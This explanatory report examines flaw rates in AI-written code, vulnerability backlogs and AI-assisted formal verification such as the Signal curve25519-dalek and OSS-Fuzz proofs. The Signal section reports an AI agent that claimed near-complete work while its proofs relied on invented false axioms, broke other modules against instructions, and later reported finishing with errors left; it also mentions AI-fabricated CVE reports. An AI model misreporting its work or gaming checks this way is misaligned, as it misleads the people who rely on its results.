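Reasoning seems to help a little. In Veracode's 2026 report, reasoning models passed 56% of tasks and other models 51%. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues had five models each complete ten risky pieces of code in four languages, repeating each task ten times. Averaged across the languages, the three reasoning models produced flawed code in 64% to 69% of samples, and the other two in 74% and 77%. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in age, size and training.

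General instructions to write secure code have had mixed results. Blain and Noiseux added them to 50 of their prompts, and the average share of flawed code fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The instructions mentioned integer overflow, yet the memory flaws hardly changed. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues measured larger effects using GitHub's CodeQL analyser and some checks of their own. The table gives averages over their five models, except for extra training, which was averaged over four.

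| Method | What the researchers did | Cut in flawed samples | Cut in total severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | Showed the model insecure code and told it to avoid that | 12% | 20% |
| Checklist | Listed good practices, such as checking all input | 36% | 44% |
| Self-written instructions | Had the model write its own prompt for secure coding | 46% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further on secure examples | 65% | 80% |

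These cuts are relative to a baseline in which about 70% of samples had flaws, so even the best kind of prompt left more than a third of all samples flawed.

Security advice can work much better when it addresses the weaknesses a task is likely to involve. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that identifies these weaknesses and then warns the model about them. With these warnings, 94% of a small model's C++ outputs were safe, compared with 14% when the warnings were about randomly chosen weaknesses.

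*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports that when a model received relevant requirements from a security database, the share of its working BaxBench applications that withstood the benchmark's exploits rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. With a reminder written to match BaxBench's own exploits, 27 applications worked and 23 of those were secure. Developers rarely know in advance which attacks to expect, and one who could write such a reminder would already have worked out much of a security specification.

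Fine-tuning gave the largest improvement in the table, but the researchers trained the models on secure solutions to the same ten scenarios they later tested them on. Part of the gain may come from remembering the answers, so the models would probably improve less on unfamiliar tasks.

Both prompts and training sometimes replaced one flaw with another. For example, when models wrote code to check a user's input, they sometimes used a search pattern so inefficient that an attacker could freeze the program with carefully chosen text. Across all the models, such replacements were least common after fine-tuning, but fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still introduced a new weakness in 15% of its combinations of task and language.

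## What happens to AI-written code in real projects?

In controlled tests, researchers scan whatever the model produces, but developers in real projects may reject the code, edit it or repair it later. The code that ends up in a repository could therefore have fewer flaws per line than code straight from a model, or more if people accept large changes without reading them. To find out, researchers first have to work out which code a model wrote, and repositories don't reliably record that.

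### How researchers recognise AI-written code

One way to identify AI-written code is by labels in a project's history. Claude Code and some other agents add a line to each commit naming the tool as co-author, and some agents commit under their own account name or email address. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues collected 302,579 commits labeled in these ways for *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026). They checked 99 by hand, and all were labeled correctly.

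Much AI-written code isn't labelled as such. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, searched 321,080 commits to popular C and C++ projects and found signs of AI use in only 2.2%. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace, and developers can delete the labels other tools add. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes 205 repositories from a dataset of logged coding sessions, 117 of which had no AI-authored commits. Labelled samples therefore consist mostly of code from tools that label their commits by default. Claude Code accounts for 66% of the functions Farhad and Dass collected, and one project supplied 29% of them.

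Other researchers search for comments in which developers say where the code came from. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" in February 2024 and ended up with 7,703 files, about 92% of them attributed to ChatGPT. This method favours people who paste code from a chatbot and say so, and it probably misses most of the work of today's coding agents.

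A trained detector can estimate how much code is AI-written without relying on developers to label it honestly. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined five existing detectors of AI-written text into one and ran it on GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. It marked between 25% and 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language. That is more than ten times the share of commits with labels in the C and C++ projects, and the gap is far too large for differences between the samples to explain. Either the labels miss most AI-written code or the detector flags a lot of human code, and both are probably true.

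### Flaws in labelled code

Schreiber and Tippe scanned their files with CodeQL and found at least one weakness in 12.1% of them. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python and 3% to 7% for TypeScript. The rules they used also cover general code quality, so some of these weaknesses probably have little to do with security.

Farhad and Dass ran three pattern-matching tools on 21,430 C and C++ functions and counted a function as vulnerable if at least two of the tools flagged it. They counted 7.2% as vulnerable. Nearly two-thirds of those involved unsafe copying into a buffer or writing past its end, mistakes that a memory-safe language would mostly prevent. Neither study included human-written code, so neither can show whether these rates are unusual.

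Liu and colleagues used a more careful design, scanning each file just before and just after an AI-labelled commit to separate the problems the commit introduced from those already there. Their sample covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They found 484,366 new issues, of which 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make a program harder to maintain. Another 4.7%, or 22,687, were security issues, which came from 1.7% of the commits.

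Some of these were plainly dangerous. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote a function that put a user-supplied table name directly into a database command, and the code stayed in the repository for several weeks. Many others were only risky patterns. The largest group, with 8,677 cases, was code that builds a file path from variable parts, which is harmless unless an outsider controls one of those parts.

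Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of the project. Overall, 22.7% were.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share doesn't fall steadily with age. This suggests that most issues disappear within the first three months and the rest tend to stay, but the comparison is loose because the rows describe different code. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for unrelated reasons. The rate covers every kind of issue, and nine-tenths of them are code smells, so the rate for security flaws could be quite different.

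AI-labelled commits also removed problems. They fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed (roughly 22,500 against 15,000). Commits that add features usually add more issues than they remove, whoever writes them, so these figures alone don't show that AI makes software less safe. Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison because they couldn't be sure that unlabelled commits were free of AI-written code.

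### What a weak detector can and can't show

Wang and colleagues compare AI and human code. Besides following the 1,000 repositories from 2022 to mid-2025, they ran their detector on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. It attributed less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI-written code, but 50.7% of those involving incorrectly escaped output (CWE-1236) and 43.1% of those involving weak cryptography (CWE-916). Vulnerabilities attributed to AI were about as severe as the others, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI-attributed vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the others.

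These results depend on the accuracy of the detector, which classified 72% of its test files correctly. Its published scores imply that it wrongly labeled about 29% of the human-written files as AI-written. If it made the same errors in real projects, a repository with no AI-written code would appear to be 29% AI-written. The reported shares for Java (25%) and C (27%) are below that level, so they are compatible with no AI use. TypeScript's 45% would correspond to a true share of about 39%.

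The errors may well be worse in real projects. All the human-written test files date from 2008 to 2010, so the test couldn't show whether the detector mistakes modern human code for AI-written code. One of the paper's charts puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, which is very hard to believe because Copilot only went on general sale that year and ChatGPT appeared in its last weeks.

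The paper is also inconsistent about where AI-written code is concentrated. Its abstract mentions tests, documentation and routine connecting code, and describes core logic as mostly human-written. But the detector flagged 39% of documentation files, 34% of core logic, 22% of tests and 10% of configuration files. By this count, core logic is mostly human-written, but less so than tests are.

The paper's comparison of flaws introduced and flaws fixed has the same problem. One part reports that AI accounts for a larger share of introductions than of fixes in every language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. Another part says AI's share of fixes was higher than its share of introductions throughout 2022. The abstract also says that AI-introduced defects persist longer when review is shallow. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for how long they persist, so the survival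 rates from Liu and colleagues are better evidence.

The concentration in particular weaknesses is the most useful finding, because a detector that made random errors would inflate every category equally. But the detector may simply be flagging a style of code in which these mistakes are common.

### AI-written and human code in the same projects

The fairest comparison of AI-written and human-written code is in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026). Using data up to the end of 2025, they identified AI-written code from developers' comments and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. For each piece, they looked for up to two human-written pieces of similar length in the same language and repository, as close as possible in the folder structure. The human code had to predate the project's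 first known use of AI. They ended up with about 44,000 AI-written pieces and 81,000 human-written ones.

CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Much of that difference comes from alerts about unused or ineffective code, which are unrelated to security. They made up about half of all alerts and were more common in the human sample. Without those two categories, the densities are about 5.6 and 6.6. The densities of alerts that CodeQL rates as high-risk are nearly identical, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI-written code and 0.52 for human code.

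The results varied by language. AI-written code had more high-risk alerts in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. The Python result is the opposite of what Improta and colleagues found when they scanned models' unedited output. Perhaps developers discard or repair the worst suggestions before committing them, but this is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and analysers.

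In the 90 days after a commit, developers returned to AI-written code somewhat more often and were slightly more likely to make a change described as a fix. A minority of cases accounted for most of the extra activity. Some of those fixes may have repaired flaws that CodeQL can't detect.

The study's main weakness is its sample. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment have usually pasted in a function or a file themselves, and they had to read enough of it to know where it belonged. The findings may not apply to an agent that edits 30 files while its user does something else. The labels also contain errors. In a manual check, 13 of 100 functions were not clearly AI-written, and such errors make the two groups look more alike than they are.

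### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, instead starts from published vulnerabilities and traces them back to the code that introduced them. For the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, it lists 78 vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, and rates 43 of them as high or critical. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

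For each vulnerability, Vibe Security Radar looks for the commit that fixed it. It then uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. Finally, it uses language models to examine the project's history and assess whether the AI-written code caused the flaw.

The count is almost certainly too low, because a vulnerability can drop out at every stage:

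- Many flaws never receive a public identifier, so they never enter the search.
- The tracker scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% of them came with a fix. The 78 cases therefore come from about 11,200 traceable vulnerabilities.
- The commit that introduced the flaw may have no signature. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code, but its developers removed most of the labels, and the lab could confirm only about 20 cases.

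Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number was probably five to ten times higher, or 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. The estimate is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw.

Some errors can instead attribute people's bugs to AI. *Between the Commits* notes that tracing a bug through `git blame` can identify the wrong commit, such as one that only reformatted the line. An agent that tidies up old code could then get the blame for a flaw that a person wrote years earlier, unless the language models detect the mistake.

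Zhao told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count of 78 is a lower bound, because the remaining cases aren't known to be human-written. Dividing it by 11,200 therefore doesn't show that AI causes 0.7% of vulnerabilities. Flaws also take time to surface. Heartbleed went unnoticed for about two years, and most AI-written code is younger than that.

The rise from six to 35 is just as hard to interpret, because AI-written code and the effort to find flaws were both growing. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Some CVEs are also fake. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI had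 invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from one GitHub repository, all of which reached the US government's database. CVE counts show that AI tools introduce serious vulnerabilities into software people use, but we can't estimate *d* from them.

### Leaked credentials

Programmers sometimes commit secrets, such as passwords and access keys, along with their code, and anyone who can read the repository can then use them. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding these secrets, scans public commits on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and reports that AI-assisted commits leaked them at twice the usual rate. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* gives the rates as 3.2% for commits that Claude Code co-authored and 1.5% for all commits.

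This is the clearest field evidence that AI-written code is worse, but the comparison is per commit and doesn't match similar developers or projects. If an agent's commits are twice as long as other commits, the rates per line would be about the same. People who build with Claude Code may also be newer to programming, or more likely to be working on apps that need access keys. Mao and colleagues, who compared code within the same projects, found fewer hard-coded secrets in AI-written code than in human code. The doubled rate may therefore be due more to who uses Claude Code, and for what, than to the code it writes.

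Leaks also grew more slowly than commits. GitGuardian counted 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, up 42.7%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The company emphasises that secrets are growing faster than the number of developers, which is also true, but commits are the better denominator for estimating density.

Leaked credentials often stay usable. GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Coding agents can't be responsible for leaks from 2022. The owners never cancelled those credentials, and new leaks are now adding to them faster than before.

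### Can review and repair keep up?

Models can write code much faster than people can read it. Liu and colleagues mention a compiler to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. At 300 lines an hour, a rate assumed for illustration, a careful reviewer would need nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to read those lines once.

According to GitHub's figures, developers merge the great majority of agents' pull requests within two weeks. But agents are opening many more of them, so the number not merged in that time rose from roughly 3 million in March 2026 to 11 million in September, including those that developers rejected. Since most AI-written code isn't stuck waiting for a reviewer, the more likely problem is that people look at each change less closely or leave the checking to other AI systems.

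None of the repository studies timed reviewers, but Mao and colleagues measured how long after a commit a second developer first changed the code. The average was 28 days for AI-written code and 11 days for human code. A second developer working on the code has a chance to notice flaws, and that chance came later for AI-written code.

Security teams also have a backlog. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 40 software vendors early access to Claude Mythos to search for vulnerabilities. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by late July the project had produced over 23,000 findings and 126 published CVEs. Not all of the difference is unfinished work, since some findings may be duplicates or harmless, and vendors keep others secret until a fix is ready. Still, Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* concludes that the bottleneck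 is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Sonatype sells software security products, but the Glasswing figures support its conclusion. Invented reports like those Constantin describes add to the backlog, because somebody has to investigate each one.

AI also helps with repairs. Sonatype lists four AI programs whose discoveries have led to CVEs in widely used software, including OpenSSL, Firefox and the Linux kernel. Most of the code in these projects is older than coding agents, so AI is helping to remove flaws that people introduced. This raises *r* in the formula for the stock of vulnerabilities, in code that many attackers can reach. Ordinary projects benefit too. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which Copilot wrote a risky system command and a later Copilot-assisted commit removed it.

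*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested how well four Claude models repair their own code in a laboratory setting. The models wrote programs for 26 security-sensitive prompts. Another model reviewed each program, and the first model then revised it. Findings from two static analysers fell by 42%. They fell by 57% when the model also saw the analysers' findings, but this figure overstates the improvement because the same analysers did the grading. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs, depending on the model and set-up, introduced a new kind of finding. Surikov checked that the revised programs were valid Python but not that they still did their job, so a repair that broke a feature could have counted as a success.

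A repair also has to reach the people who run the software. When a library publishes a fix, every program that uses the library stays exposed until its developers switch to the fixed version and their users install the update. Tools can open the pull requests automatically, but someone has to check those too. Sonatype puts the time from disclosure to attack at under a day, so attacks may begin before users have the fix.

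### More code at a similar density

On balance, the field evidence suggests that AI leads to more code with roughly the same density of flaws. The matched comparison by Mao and colleagues deserves the most weight because it is the only one that holds project, language and code length roughly constant. It found no difference in high-risk alerts. GitGuardian's doubled leak rate is evidence against this conclusion, but it covers only one kind of mistake and has several possible explanations besides worse code.

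This conclusion is much more reliable for code from 2025 and earlier than for the code agents are writing now. Newer models do better on tests such as SusVibes, which should lower the density, but people probably read less of the code that agents write, which should raise it. Nobody has yet published a matched comparison for the agents that drove the growth in 2026.

A similar density of vulnerabilities isn't reassuring when the volume of code grows this quickly. If lines of code grew as fast as GitHub's commits, 2.7-fold in a year, the number of new vulnerabilities would also have grown 2.7-fold. To keep that number constant, the density across all new code would have had to fall by 63%, and no field study has found an improvement close to that size.

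## Can proofs be added to existing code as fast as new code arrives?

Adding proofs shrinks the stock of vulnerabilities only if it removes flaws faster than new code brings them in. The earlier formula for that stock counted removals as a number per month. But defenders usually find more flaws when there are more to find, so it makes sense to treat removals as a share of the stock instead. Let *G* be the number of new lines per year, *N* the stock of vulnerabilities and *r* the share of that stock that defenders remove each year, with *d* still the vulnerability density of new code. Then the stock changes each year by

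Δ*N* = *Gd* − *rN*

If *G*, *d* and *r* stay constant, the stock settles at *Gd*/*r*, where removals equal arrivals.

In a hypothetical example, programmers and models add 100 million lines of code a year with one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, or 100,000 new vulnerabilities a year. Defenders remove 25% of existing vulnerabilities each year, which keeps the total steady at 400,000. The volume of new code then jumps to 250 million lines a year and stays there.

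| What else changes (invented numbers) | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 550,000 | 662,500 | 746,875 | 1,000,000 |
| Defenders remove 50% a year instead of 25% | 450,000 | 475,000 | 487,500 | 500,000 |
| Density falls by 60% | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

Density has to fall by 60% to keep the inflow level, whatever the starting numbers.

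Yearly growth would be worse than a single jump. If volume grew 2.5-fold every year, the stock of flaws would eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, whatever fixed share defenders removed each year. Most flaws would then be less than a year old, so removing older ones would help little. Defenders who removed every flaw in the year after it arrived would have a stock only 30% smaller than defenders who removed a quarter of the stock each year.

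The verified share of code can also fall while the amount of verified code grows. Suppose the world has 1 billion lines of code, and 10 million of them, or 1%, have proofs. Over the next year, verified code grows by 50% to 15 million lines, but the total doubles to 2 billion, so the verified share drops to 0.75%. The share rises only when verified code grows by a larger percentage than all code.

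### Where the model is too simple

The term *rN* is accurate only if defenders can do more work when the backlog is larger, and small teams often can't. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Just over 400 reports in twelve months led to 43 published CVEs, but engineers also had to investigate the reports that didn't lead to one. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that a month into Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

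If a team can fix only a limited number of flaws each year, the number left in the code never settles at a steady level, and it rises in any year when new flaws exceed that limit. Better-staffed projects can raise the limit, as Mozilla did when it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

Like the earlier formula, the model counts every flaw equally, even those that attackers can barely use. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) looks at 27 of Mythos's findings that received CVE numbers. Mythos had rated eight as critical, but only one was still rated critical after outside scoring and the maintainers' assessments. To exploit one of the downgraded flaws, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential.

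Developers can reduce users' exposure to flaws without finding them. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary attack surface in 25 projects. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, anyone could reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature without logging in, even though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's developers then released a version in which strangers can no longer reach some 20% of the code. This would leave *N* unchanged in the model, but it protects users from any undiscovered flaws in that code.

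The removal term is realistic in one respect, since old code does have fewer flaws per line because people have had longer to find them. In 2024, Google's security engineers estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. They looked mainly at memory errors in Android and in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. The higher figure is based on the lifetimes of flaws in those two projects, and the lower one on lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, these figures correspond to removing 22% to 33% of them a year, so the invented 25% is about right for well-maintained projects.

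Rapid growth therefore raises a codebase's average flaw density even if new code is no worse than before. Suppose again that defenders remove 25% of flaws a year. A codebase that has grown by the same number of lines every year for ten years has about 38% of the flaw density of new code. If each year's additions are instead 2.5 times the previous year's, 60% of all lines are from the latest year, and the codebase has 86% of the flaw density of new code.

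Adding proofs to code written last month removes more flaws per line than adding them to code that thousands of people have examined for a decade, although a flaw in the older code may affect far more users. For a related reason, Android's developers concentrated on writing new code in safer languages.

Flaws don't disappear on their own, however. TechRadar reports that one of the 25 projects had contained a flaw for 21 years. One setting made clients prove their identity with a certificate, but a second setting that should only have delayed this check switched it off. The decay rates from Android also may not apply to a weekend app that nobody has opened since its author finished it.

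### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

The standard example of how much work proof used to take is seL4, an operating system kernel (the program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and 435 lines of verified C per person-year.

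According to the seL4 developers' 2009 paper, about nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself. Counting only those 11 gives about 790 lines per person-year. The kernel also had around 600 lines of assembly code, which the original proof assumed to be correct.

Claude added nearly 500,000 lines to a compiler in a few weeks. At 435 lines per person-year, verifying those lines would take more than 1,100 person-years, a gap that no plausible amount of hiring could have closed. The seL4 researchers looked for ways to scale up verification, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes two: estimating the effort of a proof in advance, and generating code and proof together.

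Proofs were still slow to write in mid-2025. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that one proof about the company's blockchain software took four person-weeks that July, when coding agents were much less useful for such work than they later became. The proof was about a model of the design, and its main result was that every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

### The Signal verification

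A much lower figure began to circulate in 2026. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses for the arithmetic behind its encryption keys. The work took half a day and cost less than $500, compared with five months for three specialists. Inc. Russia, for example, reported the time and cost accurately but wrongly said that the tool had verified Signal's protocol.

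The CryptoProver system works in Verus, an extension of Rust with built-in specifications and proofs. People supplied a contract for each of the library's public functions, stating what the function requires and guarantees. They also supplied a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts. Claude Fable 5 then had to work out which intermediate statements about the internal functions would be enough to establish the contracts, and how to prove each one.

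The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Verus accepted the finished library without errors, and the executable code was unchanged. The researchers had removed the specialists' proof from the machine, and the model wrote a different one. It used 196 proof functions to the specialists' 235 and about half as many lines, and it organised much of the argument differently. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, also succeeded, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

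Sun and colleagues caution against comparing 11.4 hours directly with five months. The five months are calendar time, and the 11.4 hours began only after people had written the contracts, assembled the trusted facts, divided the library into targets and chosen the order in which to prove them. The researchers had also developed CryptoProver on this library, which they chose partly because a human proof existed for comparison. The result shows whether the library computes the right answers, but doesn't cover attacks such as guessing a key from how long a calculation takes.

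An earlier attempt shows why the software around the model matters. Sun and colleagues removed the proofs from the library, leaving 1,178 gaps, and ran a simpler version of their system for 52 hours, which cost $1,452. The agent reported completing 97.1% of the work. An audit found that 11 of its "proofs" rested on axioms the agent had made up (axioms are statements that the checker accepts without proof). Ten of these were false for some inputs. In five other cases, a proof worked in its own module but broke the proofs in another.

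The researchers had told the agent not to do either, but nothing enforced the instructions. The agent never broke the rule against changing the specification, which they enforced automatically. The same model proved correct versions of all 11 statements in a fresh session for $45. CryptoProver now rejects new axioms and rechecks related modules after every round. When the researchers gave Fable 5 the final task without CryptoProver's checks and tools, it spent $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but left seven errors.

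*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost of AI-written proofs for Rust cryptography at a few dollars per line of code, though the cost varies widely with the algorithm and the model. At an assumed $3 a line, proving 500,000 lines would cost $1.5 million. If people wrote the proofs at seL4's rate, and a person-year cost an assumed $200,000, the same work would cost about $230 million.

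That comparison makes AI look better than it would on most software, because cryptography is unusually well suited to proof. The functions are small, and a published standard specifies exactly what each must compute. For a second library, which implements the ChaCha20 cipher, Sun and colleagues wrote the specification themselves from such a standard, and the model then completed the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. Most software has no such document, so, as Metz notes in *The New York Times*, somebody has to write the specification first. If proofs cost a few dollars a line, writing specifications may well become the larger expense.

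### The 123 libraries

A study that Anthropic published on 22 October 2026 got around this problem by taking its specifications from existing tests. The study, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, written with the verification firm Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects.

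A project in OSS-Fuzz has small test programs that pass arbitrary data to one of its functions. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that 239 entry points, where a test passes data into a library, would not lead to failures under stated conditions. Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proofs. Nobody had to decide from scratch what each library should do, because "it must not crash on any input" is a useful requirement for almost any program.

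Claude worked on machine code for RISC-V, a processor design, instead of the source code. The proof is about the instructions that the processor will run, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. But it covers only those instructions. Most phones and servers use other processor designs, so the versions of these libraries that most people run would need their own proofs or a further argument that they behave the same way.

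The 180 million lines of proof average about 1.5 million lines per library and 750,000 per entry point. The average entry point therefore has a proof nearly four times as long as the original proof for all of seL4. Nobody will read proofs this long, but length is a poor guide to difficulty, because proofs about individual machine instructions can be long and repetitive.

The work also uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine. One was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which a fuzzer trying many small inputs would be unlikely to create. A third was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired bugs itself and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. This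 could raise *r* considerably because finding a flaw, fixing it and checking the fix become one job, though maintainers still have to accept the changes.

Each proof for the 123 verified libraries covers only particular properties, inputs and assumptions, and code that the tests never reach remains unverified. The programs were also single-threaded (they did one thing at a time) and ran in a simplified model of Linux. Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make such work much cheaper, which suggests that cost is still an obstacle.

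The study also covered only a small part of the available software. OSS-Fuzz already included 1,000 projects in August 2023, so the study's 123 libraries are at most about an eighth of the projects with suitable tests. Projects in OSS-Fuzz are themselves a tiny fraction of those on GitHub.

Crashes are also a shrinking part of the problem. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, an AI system built by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. NOVA found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects, and only 8% were of kinds that fuzzers are good at finding. Many of the others were access-control flaws, in which a program checks who a user is but not whether that user may do what they are asking. These flaws don't make a program crash, so a proof that it never crashes would not help. Ruling them out requires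 a specification of who may do what, and no existing fuzz test contains one.

### Keeping proofs valid

Because an edit can invalidate a proof, the rate at which people and agents edit existing code matters as much as the amount of code. Suppose verifiers can prove *P* lines a year and edits invalidate a share *c* of the verified lines each year. If repairing a proof takes as much effort as writing it, the amount of verified code levels off at *P*/*c*, when the verifiers spend all their time on repairs. For illustration, if *P* is 100,000 lines and *c* is 20%, the limit is 500,000 lines. If agents rewrite the code so often that *c* reaches 100%, the limit falls to 100,000 lines.

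AI agents can lower this limit by editing more code, which raises *c*, or raise it by repairing proofs with less effort. If a repair took a tenth of the original effort, the limits in this example would be ten times higher.

Proofs can even break when nobody touches the code. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a set of memory operations in SPARK, a verified language, that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code still worked, but the latest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof because its search methods had changed. Ochem knew what the repair involved but estimated that it would take several days, so for years it wasn't worth doing. A coding agent made the repair practical, helped by the old code, which already contained the specifications and much of the reasoning behind the proof. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK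 tools, though the example isn't flattering to the older tools.

Changes in requirements are harder to deal with than changes in tools. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that much of the verification has to be redone when requirements change, and that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them. If a company decides that administrators may now read users' files, somebody has to revise the specification before any model can repair the proof.

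Developers could treat proofs as disposable. If a model can prove a library again for a few hundred dollars, nobody has to understand or preserve the previous proof. But 11.4 hours is a long time to wait after every edit, so this would work only if most edits affected just a few modules. Sun and colleagues regard the maintainability of their generated proofs as an open question.

Some teams already check proofs continuously. Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code* reports that proofs about Signal's protections against future quantum computers are kept in the same repository as the protocol and rechecked every time the code changes. These proofs are separate from the work on curve25519-dalek, and the protocol's designers planned for formal analysis from the start.

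In May 2026, Apple published proofs that its code for two algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, matches the US standards for them. The code is part of corecrypto, Apple's widely used cryptography library. ML-KEM lets two devices agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

Positive Technologies' *Apple has published the formal verification results for its implementations* describes how engineers from Apple and Galois, a verification company, started from a reference version of each algorithm and proved that faster versions, including some in assembly code for Apple's own processors, give the same results. This should limit maintenance because, when Apple designs a new processor, its engineers can write another fast version and prove that it matches the reference, without changing the standard or the reference.

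According to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next gen attacks*, the proofs also exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. The omission could have produced wrong output in rare cases, and ordinary tests had not caught it. The engineers also had to fix an error in a third-party proof they had relied on.

Even in these favourable conditions, verification slows development. Inc. Russia reports that Apple updates the library cautiously because the audits take so long. That pace is acceptable for an algorithm whose definition may stay fixed for decades, but a team whose agents change its product hundreds of times a day could not work this way.

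### Is a verified core enough?

Many supporters of formal verification would reply that proofs never had to keep up with all new code, and that a falling share of verified code is harmless if the code that matters most is verified. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, argues that most work is not valuable enough to need formal methods, and that even in valuable software it almost never makes sense to verify the whole application. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* likewise finds verification uneconomical in most contexts but increasingly attractive for infrastructure that many other systems depend on. The first finding is more credible than the second because Nethermind sells verification and has a commercial interest in promoting it.

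Apple's library is a good example of such a core. It is small and changes slowly, and Apple's main security frameworks all rely on it. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* argues more generally that hardening one operating system, browser or compiler protects thousands of systems downstream.

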